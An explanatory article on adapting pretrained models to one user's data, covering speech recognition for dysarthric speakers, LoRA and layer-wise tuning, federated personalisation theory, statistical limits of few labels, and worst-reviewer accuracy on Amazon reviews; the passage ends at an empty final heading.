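# Fine-tuning a public pretrained model on one person's data

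## Why a model trained on everyone is adapted to one person

Personal fine-tuning is the further training of a machine learning model on labelled examples from one user to make it more accurate for that user. The base model is the model before it has been trained on any of the user's data. Companies and research groups usually train base models on public data, or on data pooled from many people, and judge them by their average accuracy. People differ from each other, so a model with good average accuracy can still be very inaccurate for some of them. Researchers have tried personal fine-tuning on systems including speech recognisers, phone keyboards, health monitors and language models.

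Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, does well on ordinary speech but can fail for an individual speaker. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) reports its results for a German speaker with dysarthria, a disorder in which nervous system damage weakens control of the speech muscles. Whisper's word error rate on this speaker's recordings was 128.4%. The rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, and it can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert words that nobody said. The researchers then trained Whisper further on 1.4 hours of the speaker's own recordings, changing only its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The error rate fell to 15.8%.

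Those 1.4 hours were the speaker's personal set, the labelled examples available from one user for fine-tuning. A labelled example pairs an input with its right answer, here a recording and the sentence the speaker was reading aloud. The researchers measured the error rate on a held-out set, another 1.1 hours of labelled recordings that they kept out of training. They needed separate recordings because a large model can more or less memorise a small personal set, so a good score on that set wouldn't show how well the model handles new recordings.

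A personal set of 1.4 hours can be enough because the model does not have to learn German, or what speech is, from it. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, a study of personal models for people with impaired speech, started from a base model trained on 162,000 hours of typical speech, so the personal recordings only had to supply what was different about each speaker. A model can also be trained on the user's data alone, without a base model. Li, Waleed and Salam (2023), in *A Survey on Personalized Affective Computing in Human-Machine Interaction*, describe such user-only models for recognising emotions, and say they suit projects with few users who will each keep the same model for a long time.

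### How one person's data can differ

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) sorts the differences between users into several kinds, three of which matter most here.

- **Input shift:** the user's inputs look different, but the right answer for a given input is the same for everyone. Two people write the same word with a different slant.
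- **Concept shift:** the same input has a different right answer for different users. "It does the job" means three stars from one reviewer and four from another.
- **A change in how often each answer occurs:** one group of phone users types an emoji that another group hardly ever uses.

The distinction determines whether a single shared model could ever be good enough. Under input shift it could, at least in principle, because there is one correct rule and the base model was trained on too few inputs like this user's. More varied public data would help. Under concept shift, no amount of public data is enough, because the model also needs information about the person. Suppose that 60 reviewers in 100 give three stars with the words "It does the job" and the other 40 give four. A model given only the words can do no better than predict three stars, which is wrong for 40 of the reviewers however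 many reviews it was trained on.

Dysarthric speech is mostly a case of input shift, but not entirely, because one speaker's slurred version of a word may sound like another speaker's version of a different word. Most users probably show a mixture of input shift and differences in the correct output for the same input.

People also change over time. Ye, Sakurai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition with Data Heterogeneity*, distinguish differences between people, such as whether they make coffee in the morning or the evening, from changes within one person, such as a walk that changes with their health. Personal fine-tuning deals with differences between people, but it can make changes within one person harder to handle, because the model fits the person as they were when the labels were collected. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025),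 in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, raise this concern about speakers whose speech changes over time.

A fine-tuned model can also do worse when the same person speaks in a different situation. The German speaker recorded the 1.4 hours by reading fairy tales aloud. On everyday sentences that the speaker had corrected in a phone app, the same fine-tuned model had a word error rate of 38.0%, compared with 15.8% for reading. (The speaker had most reason to correct sentences the app had got wrong, which would widen the gap.) A held-out set drawn from the same sessions as the personal set would not have shown this gap.

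### Ways to adapt a model

The simplest method is to tune all the weights. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which uses a table of weights to transform its input and passes the result on. The training program runs the model on a few examples from the personal set and measures how far the outputs are from the labels. It then calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next few examples. It should stop when accuracy no longer improves on a separate portion of the user's labeled data. This portion must be different from the held-out set, because choosing the stopping point on the held-out set would inflate the score.

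Tuning every weight requires storing a full copy of the model for each user. It also adjusts millions or billions of weights using perhaps a few hundred labels, so the model can fit the quirks of those labels and lose some of what it learned in pretraining. Freezing most of the network reduces both problems. In last-layer tuning, the program updates only the final layer, which turns the features computed by earlier layers into an answer. A developer can instead tune the first block of layers, or one in the middle, and freeze the rest.

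A LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation) keeps every original weight frozen and adds a small trainable correction. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns and replace it by

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks the rank r, which is usually small. B starts out as all zeros, so the adapted model begins as an exact match for the base model and moves away from it only as training goes on.

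In GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, one attention matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288 and so has about 151 million weights. With r = 4, B and A together have 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 weights, which is 1,536 times fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, which reduced the file for one adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted models then take up about 354 GB, including the base model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 TB. However, if a server merges an adapter into the base weights for speed, it cannot easily process requests from different users together.

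A small correction can change W in only r independent directions. This limit did no harm on the language tasks that Hu and colleagues tried, where LoRA matched or beat full tuning. But it did on the German speaker, where Huber and colleagues got results between 15% and 39% worse, in relative terms, with rank-8 adapters than with full tuning on the same amount of data. They suspect that the speech was too different from anything in Whisper's training data for the adapter to make up the difference.

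In-context examples don't change the model's weights. The developer puts some of the user's labelled examples in the prompt before the new input, and the model uses them only for that request. The developer therefore doesn't have to train and store a model for each user, and Huber and colleagues point to recent work that tries the method on dysarthric speech for this reason. However, the examples take up room in every prompt, and the base model must be able to use them. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3 worked significantly better than putting examples in its prompt, but GPT-3 is long out of date.

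Other methods adapt a model during use without any labels. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that these methods may update the layers that rescale signals inside the network, prompts, low-rank adapters, or all the weights. A common aim is to make the predictions more confident, but a confident prediction can still be wrong. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) used one such method to continually update all the weights of an image classifier on a stream of corrupted pictures, and average accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8%. When they updated only the first block of layers, accuracy rose slightly, to 49.0%.

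### Which part to tune for which shift

People often tune only the last layer or the last few, because they expect the early layers to extract features useful to everybody. Lee and colleagues tested this with labelled data, tuning one block at a time. On blurred and noisy pictures, a clear input shift, tuning the first block alone gave 82.8% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for tuning everything and 52.6% for the base model. They then imitated an extreme concept shift by reversing the labels, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on. Tuning the last layer alone gave 93.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for tuning everything. Tuning a middle block worked best when the classes stayed the same but had new contents, such as different vegetables under the label "vegetable". On two of their seven main datasets, the best block beat full tuning by less than a percentage point.

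A two-layer network shows why it matters which layer is changed. Let its output be v·φ(Ux), where U is the first layer, φ turns negative numbers into zero, and v is the last layer. Suppose a user's inputs are a distorted version of everyone else's, Mx in place of x, and that the distortion M is reversible. Changing U to UM⁻¹ undoes it exactly. If U is frozen, changing v may not be enough, because the first layer may already have discarded information needed to produce the right answer. Now suppose the inputs are ordinary but this user's right answers are all multiplied by −1. Changing v to −v solves the problem. Changing only U may not help, because if the entries of v are all positive, the output can never fall below zero.

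Lee and colleagues also proved, for a simplified network of this kind, that full tuning on too few examples can do worse than first-layer tuning at every point in training. The last layer changes to fit those examples and no longer matches the first layer on inputs they did not cover. In their experiments, the advantage of tuning one block shrank as the number of labelled examples grew.

Huang, Millar and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Towards Low-Energy Adaptive Personalization for Resource-Constrained Devices*. The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

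| Kind of shift | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Last layer | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pictures (input shift) | 75.2 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 68.7 | 75.1 |
| New contents in the same classes | 48.6 | 57.6 | 68.3 | 60.1 | 67.3 |
| Reversed labels (concept shift) | 21.3 | 38.7 | 64.3 | 84.7 | 61.1 |

On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, tuning only the last layer used 70% less energy than tuning every layer. Tuning only the first block saved just 16%, because the error signal has to travel back through the whole network to reach it.

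All of this evidence comes from pictures with artificial changes, and no real person reverses every label. The evidence from people is thinner but points the same way. Speech researchers generally adapt the input side. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (2021) reports on models for 195 speakers that differed from the base model only in the first five layers of the encoder, the part that processes sound. For matters of taste, such as which photographs someone finds beautiful, *FedAPM* (2025) describes personal output layers as a possible method.

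Raja and colleagues compared tuning the encoder alone with tuning the whole model for eight speakers with dysarthria. They recommend tuning the encoder alone, though the average results were close. Personal tuning reduced the average word error rate from 70.9% to 36.5% with the encoder alone and to 36.9% with the whole model. Tuning the encoder alone worked better for six of the eight speakers. The two who did better with full tuning had the highest error rates after tuning, which fits Huber and colleagues' finding that a speaker whose speech the base model handles very poorly may need more of the model changed.

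The newest evidence comes from *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026), which studied five robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In all five, a change in lighting and colour called mainly for changes in the vision part, and reworded instructions for changes in the language part. But when several shifts were combined, putting all the trainable weights into the most affected part of the largest model gave 56.1% success, compared with 62.4% when the same number of weights was spread evenly and 73.4% when they were spread in proportion to estimated need. Since users also tend to combine several shifts, it seems wiser to favour the most affected part than to freeze everything else.

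Their tests on a physical robot arm show overfitting to a small dataset. After training on 20 demonstrations under new lighting, the fully tuned model succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts under that lighting, but in only 9 of 30 when the background also changed. The proportional method succeeded in 27 and 23, respectively. Every method made ten passes through the demonstrations, and full tuning might have done better with fewer.

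### Federated learning, and two questions about every case

Much of the research on personal models grew out of federated learning, which trains one shared model on data from many devices while the raw data stay on each device. A server sends the current model to a sample of devices. Each device trains it for a few steps on its own data and sends back the changed weights, which the server averages into the next version. The usual goal is the lowest average error over all devices, so the result is still a general base model, and an unusual user has little influence on it. Some systems therefore let each device keep a few layers or an adapter for itself and share the rest.

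Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, tried such splits on image, text and speech data. A small personal part brought most of the benefit of a fully personal model. But accuracy fell on some devices even as the average rose, and this happened with full personalisation too. Two standard remedies for overfitting did not prevent it. Personalisation harms a user when it makes the model less accurate for them than the base model, and that user may well never find out.

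Fine-tuning a model on one person's data therefore raises two questions. The first is how much the labels improve accuracy, which depends on how far the person's data departs from what the base model learned and on how much a few labels can reveal about that difference. The second is which users end up worse off. Identifying them requires results for individual users, since an average combines gains and losses. If those results aren't available, a developer should at least have a figure such as 10th-percentile accuracy, the level that nine in ten users reach or exceed. A developer who finds harmed users can add an acceptance gate, which deploys a personalised model only if it passes a test on that user's held-out data.

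## What a few personal labels can and cannot do

A simple model with one unknown number per user gives exact answers to both questions. Suppose an app predicts how many minutes a walk will take. Its predictions are right on average across users, but a given user takes b minutes longer than predicted (b is negative for a fast walker). Across all users, b has mean zero and variance t². A label is one timed walk. Traffic lights and other random factors add noise with variance s² to each time. The user times n walks, and the app records the error in each prediction.

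If the app ignores these differences, its squared error for this user is b², which averages t² over all users. If it adds the user's average difference to every prediction, the only error left is the noise in that average. Its expected square is s²/n, the same for everybody. The app can also add just a fraction w of the average difference. The correction then falls short of b by (1 − w)b on average, and its noise has variance w²s²/n, so the expected squared error is

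(1 − w)²b² + w²s²/n.

Averaging over users turns b² into t². The error is then lowest at w = nt²/(nt² + s²), where it equals

t²s²/(nt² + s²).

This blend always has a lower average error than the base model or the user's own average. With s = 2 minutes, t = 1 minute and n = 4 walks, the base model's average squared error is 1. The user's own average also has an error of 4/4 = 1, so using it alone brings no gain. The blend uses w = ½ and has an error of 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5.

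The correction still makes predictions worse for many users. With w = ½, a user's error changes from b² to (b² + 1)/4, which is an increase when |b| is below about 0.58 minutes. If b follows a normal distribution, that is 44% of users. The error falls from 4 to 1.25 for a user with b = 2 and rises from 0 to 0.25 for a user with b = 0, so a few large gains outweigh many small losses. Correcting by the user's full average would increase the error for everyone with |b| below 1, which is 68% of users.

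A cleverer choice of w would not help. If b and the noise are both normal, no other use of the same four labels gives a lower average error. The average of four walks has a standard deviation of one minute, so it cannot reliably tell a user with b = 0 from a user with b = 1. More labels do help, but slowly:

| Timed walks | Fraction w | Error of own average | Error of blend | Error of blend if b = 0 | Harmed users |
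|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 15% |

Fine-tuning does the most harm at four walks for a user whom the base model already fits perfectly, because the app barely changes the model with fewer walks and gets it nearly right with more.

The 44% figure holds only if users differ in just one way. If they differed in five independent ways, all equally large, and labels were just as informative about each, the share would fall to 11%, because few people are close to average in all five. Only measurements, such as those from phone keyboards, can give the real share.

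### How fine-tuning sets the weight

Stopping training early when fine-tuning a neural network has much the same effect as choosing a smaller w, although w is not set directly. Suppose each training step moves the correction a tenth of the way from its current value to the user's average. Starting from the base model, the correction passes the halfway point at the seventh step and is 99% of the way there after 44.

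Brasher, Roth and Wagle (2018), in *Sometimes You Want to Go Where Everybody Knows Your Name*, included the weight in their definition of personalisation. Their measure is α times the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) on the user's data plus (1 − α) times the loss on everyone's data. They compare everyone's data to a prior belief about the user, and suggest raising α as the user's labels accumulate, just as w rises in the table. They also simulated users, each with a different share of 400 emotionally charged words. With up to five users, averaging the predictions of all their models worked about as well on a user's own sentences as that user's model alone. With eight users, it was 2.2 percentage points worse, because the user's model counted for only an eighth of the result.

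The best weight depends on s² and t². A developer with many users can estimate s² from the scatter of each user's labels, and then t² from the variance of the users' averages, which is t² + s²/n. Choosing the weight is harder with a single user. In *Optimal Model Averaging*, Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021) consider how much weight to give an average from other people when combining it with the user's own. They prove that some positive weight always reduces the expected squared error, however different the other people are, as long as the user's own average contains any noise. But the best weight depends on the difference between the user and the others, which is what the user's labels are needed to estimate.

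Giving other people's data more than twice the best weight is worse than using the personal labels alone. Grimberg and colleagues calculate the case of a user whose true average is half a noise standard deviation away from everyone else's. With 20 personal labels, the best weight on the others is 0.17, and an equal blend has 1.5 times the error of the user's own average. With 100 labels, the best weight is 0.04, and an equal blend has 6.5 times the error. *Linear Speedup in Personalized Collaborative Learning* (2021) extends the trade-off from averages to training. Mixing other people's gradients (the directions in which their data would change the weights) into one user's training reduces noise but adds bias, which builds up over successive rounds.

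### One shared model or a separate one for each user

A developer might prefer a simpler rule: give everybody the shared model, or train a separate model on each user's labels. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, worked out when each choice is the best possible. They consider m users who have N labels between them, divided roughly equally. R² is the average squared distance between each user's ideal weights and the mean of those ideal weights, so it plays the part of t². Leaving out constant factors, the shared model's error above that of the user's ideal model is at most

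1/N + R²,

and for a model trained on one user's labels alone it is at most m/N, which is one divided by the number of labels per user. The threshold lies where R² is about m/N. If users differ less than that, no method can guarantee a much lower worst-case error than the shared model. If they differ more, no method can guarantee a much lower one than separate training.

The proof assumes a bounded loss that is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl and has a single lowest point. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, can meet these conditions, but a neural network generally doesn't.

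"Much lower" leaves out constant factors, which Chen and colleagues' analysis ignores. In the walking example, the threshold t² = s²/n is at four walks. There the blend has half the error of either extreme, and at any other number of walks it has more than half the error of the better one. Choosing the better extreme therefore at most doubles the blend's error, though a user might well care about a factor of two. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that the two extremes are all anyone needs in practice. The published version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), calls the result an "approximate alternative" and adds that a shared model followed by local fine-tuning is also optimal up to constant factors, under some extra conditions.

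Even if the average error across users is limited, one user's error can be much larger. If 1,000 users have equal numbers of labels, the limit guarantees only that each user's error is at most 1,000 times the average. Chen and colleagues prove limits for each user, but only by assuming that every user's ideal weights lie within a distance R of the mean. One very unusual user increases R, which weakens the guarantee for everyone else.

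Methods between the extremes train a model for each user and penalise it for moving away from the shared one. In the walking example, a penalty of the right strength gives exactly the blend. Chen and colleagues could prove only a weaker limit for one such method, FedProx, when users differ moderately, but they suspect the weakness comes from their proof. *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that learn shared and local models together, and weighs the gain in accuracy against the communication required between devices.

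Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, look at three other compromises. A developer can sort users into a few groups and train one model for each group. Alternatively, the developer can train on a mixture of the user's data and everyone's, or train two models and mix their predictions. For the mixture of data, with a share λ for the user's n labels and 1 − λ for the N pooled ones, the error due to limited data grows with

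√(λ²/n + (1 − λ)²/N).

A small λ keeps this term low when n is small, but it adds bias because the model is then fitted mostly to other people's data.

Mansour and colleagues compared these methods on handwritten characters from 900 writers whose data was not used to train the shared model. The shared model got 84.1% right, and ordinary fine-tuning on each writer's data raised this to 90.3%. Mixing data gave 90.3% and mixing models gave 90.2%, so the methods with guarantees did no better than the one without. The guarantee for their data-mixing algorithm assumes a strongly convex loss, which the network in the experiment did not have.

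Grouping, which gave each writer whichever of two shared models suited them better, reached 88.8% without any fine-tuning of weights. Picking one of two models takes far less information than adjusting a whole network, so grouping is attractive when labels are very scarce. In a test with simulated users, grouping worked best when each user had very few labels, and mixing models worked best when they had many.

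### Why there can be fewer labels than weights

Theory of this kind can be uninformative for large models. Mansour and colleagues give a standard upper limit on the error of a model trained only on one user's labels. It is proportional to √(d/n), where d measures the model's flexibility and n is the number of labeled examples. They note that d is in the millions for keyboard models, while a typical user supplies hundreds of examples. If d is one million and n is 100, the square root is 100. The loss in their analysis can never exceed 1, so the limit is correct but rules nothing out. In practice, 1.4 hours of speech was enough to repair Whisper for the German speaker.

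A likely reason is that people differ in far fewer ways than a model has weights. Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, make the idea exact for a linear model. An input x has d features, and the right answer for a given task is

y = xᵀBα + noise.

The matrix B has d rows and only k columns, and every task shares it. It turns the d features into k useful ones. The k numbers in α set how those features determine the answer, and they differ for each task. A task can stand for a user. Public data from enough varied tasks determine B, so the personal labels only have to determine α.

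If B is known exactly, reducing the error to a level e takes about k/e labels, compared with about d/e without it. Thaker and colleagues ran a simulation with d = 25 and k = 5. For those values and a target error of 0.1, the formulas give about 50 labels with B and 250 without. (These counts leave out constants, and also the extra labels that Thaker and colleagues need for differential privacy, a method that adds noise in training to limit what a model can reveal about any one example.)

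The new α doesn't need to resemble any of the public ones, so the argument works even under an extreme concept shift, where the public data alone give no idea of the right answer. Last-layer tuning has the same structure, where the frozen layers correspond to B and the last layer to α.

The argument fails if the shared features are wrong. Thaker and colleagues measure the error in B by γ, the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated sets of features. They show that this error adds about γ² to the final error, and more personal labels don't reduce that part while B stays frozen.

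Thaker and colleagues experimented with CLIP, a model trained on two billion captioned images. Before any training on the task, CLIP detected tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes with 51.2% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Its frozen features were still useful, because a new last layer trained on them reached 83.5%, compared with 78.2% for a network trained from scratch. On satellite images in 62 classes, tuning only the last layer gave 42.1% and tuning the whole model gave 58.2%, which suggests that the frozen features lacked something the task needed. These experiments used whole datasets for new tasks, not a handful of labels from one person. Thaker and colleagues also say that a linear model is a simplification of what neural networks do.

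### Correcting a model from the outside

Some models are available only as a service, so a developer can see their predictions but can't change their weights. *Personalizing Black-Box Models for Nonparametric Regression with Minimax Optimality* (Li and Zhang, 2026) corrects such a model with n labels. To predict the answer for an input x, the method takes the labelled examples whose inputs are close to x, subtracts the model's prediction from each label, and adds the average difference to the model's prediction for x. This is the walking app's correction, except that it can vary with the input.

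How well this works depends on the gap between the base model and the truth for this user. If the gap is the same everywhere, every label helps to estimate it, and the error is about s²/n. If the gap changes quickly from one input to the next, only nearby labels are any use. For a single input feature and a gap with a limited slope, the main part of the error is proportional to

(slope/n)^(2/3).

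Making the gap eight times less steep cuts the error to a quarter. A base model whose predictions are far off can still reduce the number of labels needed, provided it gets the shape right.

Li and Zhang also consider useless base models. Their method limits how steeply the base model's predictions may change around x. When the limit is zero, the base model cancels out and the estimate rests on the labels alone. The limit is chosen using a small validation set taken from the user's labels. They prove a "no-harm guarantee" that, under mild conditions, the result is no worse than an estimate from the user's labels alone, apart from constant factors and a small added error from choosing the limit. In one test, the base model returned random numbers and had a mean squared error of about 0.70. With 200 labels, the corrected model's error was 0.063, compared with 0.056 for the labels alone. With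 500 labels, the errors were 0.035 and 0.032.

For someone who already has a working model, however, the relevant comparison is with that model. If the base model is exactly right for a user, any correction estimated from noisy labels adds error. Li and Zhang prove that no method can guarantee an error much below the noise variance divided by n, even if the base model is off by the same amount everywhere. In the walking example, using the labels alone gives an error of 1, and the base model's error is already lower than that for 68% of users. A method can therefore satisfy the guarantee and still increase the error for many of them. The validation step doesn't prevent this, because the unchanged base model isn't among the candidates it chooses from.

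Correcting a base model with local labels can give better predictions than either the base model or the local labels alone. Li and Zhang predicted house prices in the San Francisco Bay Area with three base models: a formula written by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, and two models trained on data from the rest of California. All three were less accurate than a model built from 500 local labels alone. After correction with 500 local labels, all three were more accurate than that local model. Li and Zhang could show this because they had another 1,000 local records for testing, which few individual users have.

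### Checking that the personalised model is better

The measured accuracy of a model on n held-out labels has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is its true accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time, 20 labels give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.089, or 8.9 percentage points. A score of 16 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%.

Testing the base model and the personalised model on the same labels is more efficient, because cases where both are right or both are wrong cancel out. If exactly one of the two models is right in 15% of cases, a gain of 5 points means that the personalised model fixes 10% of cases and spoils 5%. Scoring each fix as +1, each spoiled case as −1 and everything else as 0 gives a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475.

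The usual standard for a test is that it should report a difference only one time in twenty when there is none, and detect a real gain of the assumed size four times in five. That requires the gain to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so the number of labels is

2.8² × 0.1475/0.05² ≈ 460.

Confirming a gain from 80% to 85% accuracy would take about 900 labels per model if each model were tested on separate examples. Larger gains are easier to confirm. If both models are tested on the same examples and differ on 15% of them, about 110 labels are enough to confirm a 10-point gain. With only 20 labels, the personalised model would have to correct at least six of the original model's errors and introduce no new ones to pass the same test, a measured gain of at least 30 points. Gains in speech recognition are easier to confirm because each recorded sentence contains several words to score,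 although errors within a sentence tend to occur together.

An acceptance gate based on 20 labels will therefore make many mistakes. Suppose it accepts a personalised model only if that model gets more of the 20 right than the base model does, and that the two again differ in 15% of cases. It would accept 18% of the personalised models that are really 5 points worse than the base model, and reject 39% of those that are really 5 points better. This is still better than accepting every personalised model, but users would regularly be given one that is worse than the base model.

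Labels kept for testing can't be used for training. If the walking app held back two of the four timed walks, the expected error of the blend would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. Those two walks would also reveal little about whether the correction had worked, because each new walk has its own noise. Even the full improvement from 1 to 0.5 would only lower the average squared error on new walks from 5 to 4.5.

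Pooling results from many users can show whether personalisation helps on average, but each user's own result remains unreliable. Ten held-out labels from each of 46 users make 460, roughly enough to confirm an average gain of 5 points if the gain doesn't vary much between users. But if 1,000 users all gained 5 points and a developer tested both models on 20 labels from each, the personalised model would still score below the base model for about 180 of them. Counting the users who appear worse off can therefore greatly overstate the harm.

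The spread of the measured gains is more informative. With 20 labels per user, chance alone gives them a standard deviation of about 8.6 points. If the developer observes 12, the true gains must also vary, with a standard deviation of about √(12² − 8.6²) = 8.4 points. If the true gains are normally distributed with an average of 5 points, about 28% of users would be worse off. The developer would know roughly how many users are harmed, but would need far more labels from each person to identify them.

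## Product reviews and the users an average hides

Measuring how accuracy varies between people requires many users with many labels each, which online shops have. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of distribution shifts, includes Amazon reviews as one of its ten datasets. The model reads a review and predicts its star rating, from one to five. The training set holds 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, with at least 75 from each. The test set holds 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people, with exactly 75 from each. Koh and colleagues picked these people at random from those with at least 150 usable reviews, so the results may not hold for casual reviewers.

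DistilBERT, a small language model, was fine-tuned on the pooled training reviews. It predicted 71.9% of the test ratings correctly, but its accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. For the bottom tenth, about 133 of the 1,334 reviewers, its accuracy was 53.8% or lower.

Little of the gap between average and 10th-percentile accuracy comes from testing on reviewers who weren't in the training set. On new reviews by people who were in it, average accuracy was 74.7% and 10th-percentile accuracy was 57.3%. Both figures are about three points higher than for the unseen reviewers, so the gap is nearly the same.

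### How much of the gap is noise

With 75 test reviews per person, measured accuracies would vary by chance even if the model were equally accurate for everybody. Koh and colleagues calculated that the 10th percentile would then be 65.4%, or 6.5 points below the average, but the observed gap is 18.1 points.

It would be wrong to conclude that noise causes 6.5 of those 18.1 points, because independent sources of variation add up as variances. In a normal distribution, the 10th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so a gap of 18.1 points implies a standard deviation of about 14.1. Sampling noise on 75 reviews has a standard deviation of about 5.2. The true accuracies then have a standard deviation of about

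√(14.1² − 5.2²) = 13.1 points,

which puts their 10th percentile at 71.9 − 1.28 × 13.1 ≈ 55%. Noise therefore accounts for only one or two points of the gap. (The estimate is rough, since accuracy can't exceed 100% and so can't be exactly normal.)

Noise matters more when researchers compare two methods. With 75 reviews per reviewer, each review changes accuracy by 1.3 points, so a reviewer's accuracy can be 53.3% or 54.7% but nothing in between. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44% of its candidate models had identical 10th-percentile accuracies. Trying many variants and keeping the best also produces gains by luck. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) estimates that, on three benchmarks, the lucky gain from picking the best of several prompts is 2.9 to 3.5 times as large for the worst-served group as for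 the whole test set.

### One model that serves everyone better

Robust training is an alternative to personalisation. It still produces one shared model, but it aims for good accuracy in every group, here for every reviewer. It needs no labels from new users and no separate weights for each of them. Koh and colleagues tried three such methods:

- **CORAL** penalises differences between reviewers in the averages and correlations of the model's internal features, so that the features look alike whoever wrote the text.
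- **IRM** (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features that allow one final layer to be the best possible for every training reviewer at once.
- **Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss.

CORAL, IRM and Group DRO didn't help. Their 10th-percentile accuracies were 52.9%, 52.4% and 53.3% respectively, and all three also lowered the average. Koh and colleagues then gave rare star ratings more weight in training, which lowered the 10th percentile to 52.0%. This weighting is the same for every reviewer, so it can't account for one being generous and another harsh.

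Liu and colleagues point out that Group DRO assumes the groups in the test also appear in training, which is false for new reviewers. That can't fully explain its poor results, because Group DRO also did worse than standard training on reviewers it had trained on (55.8% at the 10th percentile, against 57.3%).

Their own method ranks the training reviewers by accuracy after each pass through the data and gives more weight to those near the bottom. With a cutoff at the 10th percentile, the worst-served reviewers count about 3.6 times as much as usual, and those at the 5th percentile about 1.3 times. The best versions raised 10th-percentile accuracy from 53.3% to 54.7%, or one more correct rating in 75. Another version raised the worst-served reviewer's accuracy from 12.0% to 18.7%, or from 9 correct ratings to 14, but lowered the average by 1.8 points. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*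 (2021) reports a method that favours changes to the model's weights that suit several reviewers at once. On an earlier and larger version of the Amazon data, it only matched standard training at the 10th percentile.

### Why the text is not enough

Robust training can't remove a concept shift either. Of the 100 reviewers who write "It does the job", 60 mean three stars and 40 mean four. Giving the four-star reviewers extra weight can switch the model's prediction from three to four, but the model is then wrong for 60 people instead of 40.

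Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, prove a general version of this. They compare the best possible text-only model with the best possible model that also receives some information about the reviewer. Let ε be the chance that two reviewers' information would lead to different best predictions for the same text. Let γ be a margin: given the text and the information, the likeliest rating is always at least γ more probable than the next. The text-only model's error rate is then higher by at least

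γε/2.

Suppose the information completely determines the rating for each of the 100 reviewers, so that γ = 1. Two randomly chosen reviewers give different ratings with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The theorem guarantees a difference of at least 24 percentage points, and the actual difference is 40 points.

The information helps much less when one rule is right for everybody. Zhu and colleagues classified photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A large image model got 98.6% right with or without a description of the style.

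### When a group's own data do not help

Low accuracy for a reviewer doesn't prove that the reviewer has a different scale. *Seeing stars*, a paper on inferring ratings from film reviews, lists three possible obstacles: one author's high praise can look lukewarm next to another's, authors can be inconsistent in their own ratings, and the text may not fully support the rating. Only the first is a concept shift. If someone writes "Arrived on Tuesday" and gives two stars, even a model trained on that person's reviews may be unable to infer the rating from the text. Koh and colleagues also suggest that some Amazon reviewers may write reviews that reveal little about their ratings.

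One way to find out is to train a model only on the badly served group and compare it with a model trained on equally many examples from everyone. If the group follows a rule of its own, its own model should do better on that group. The Amazon data have too few reviews per person for this, but Koh and colleagues made the comparison on records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of illegally carrying a weapon. A logistic regression predicted whether each person had a weapon from details the officer could observe before the stop. They set its threshold to flag 60% of the pedestrians who had weapons, and measured precision, the share of flagged pedestrians who had one.

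Precision was 13.5% for Black pedestrians and 36.2% for white pedestrians. A model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians had a precision of 13.1% for that group. In the Bronx, the borough where precision was lowest, it was 7.5% with the general model and 7.4% with a model trained only on Bronx stops. More than 90% of the stops were of Black or Hispanic pedestrians, so a lack of data was not the cause. Koh and colleagues think that the outcomes are intrinsically noisier for some groups, and that better predictions might need details that police did not record on their forms. Fine-tuning the same model on more labels from these groups would probably not have helped. However, the comparison is between whole groups and would miss rules that differ from person to person within a group.

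### Adding data from the test reviewers

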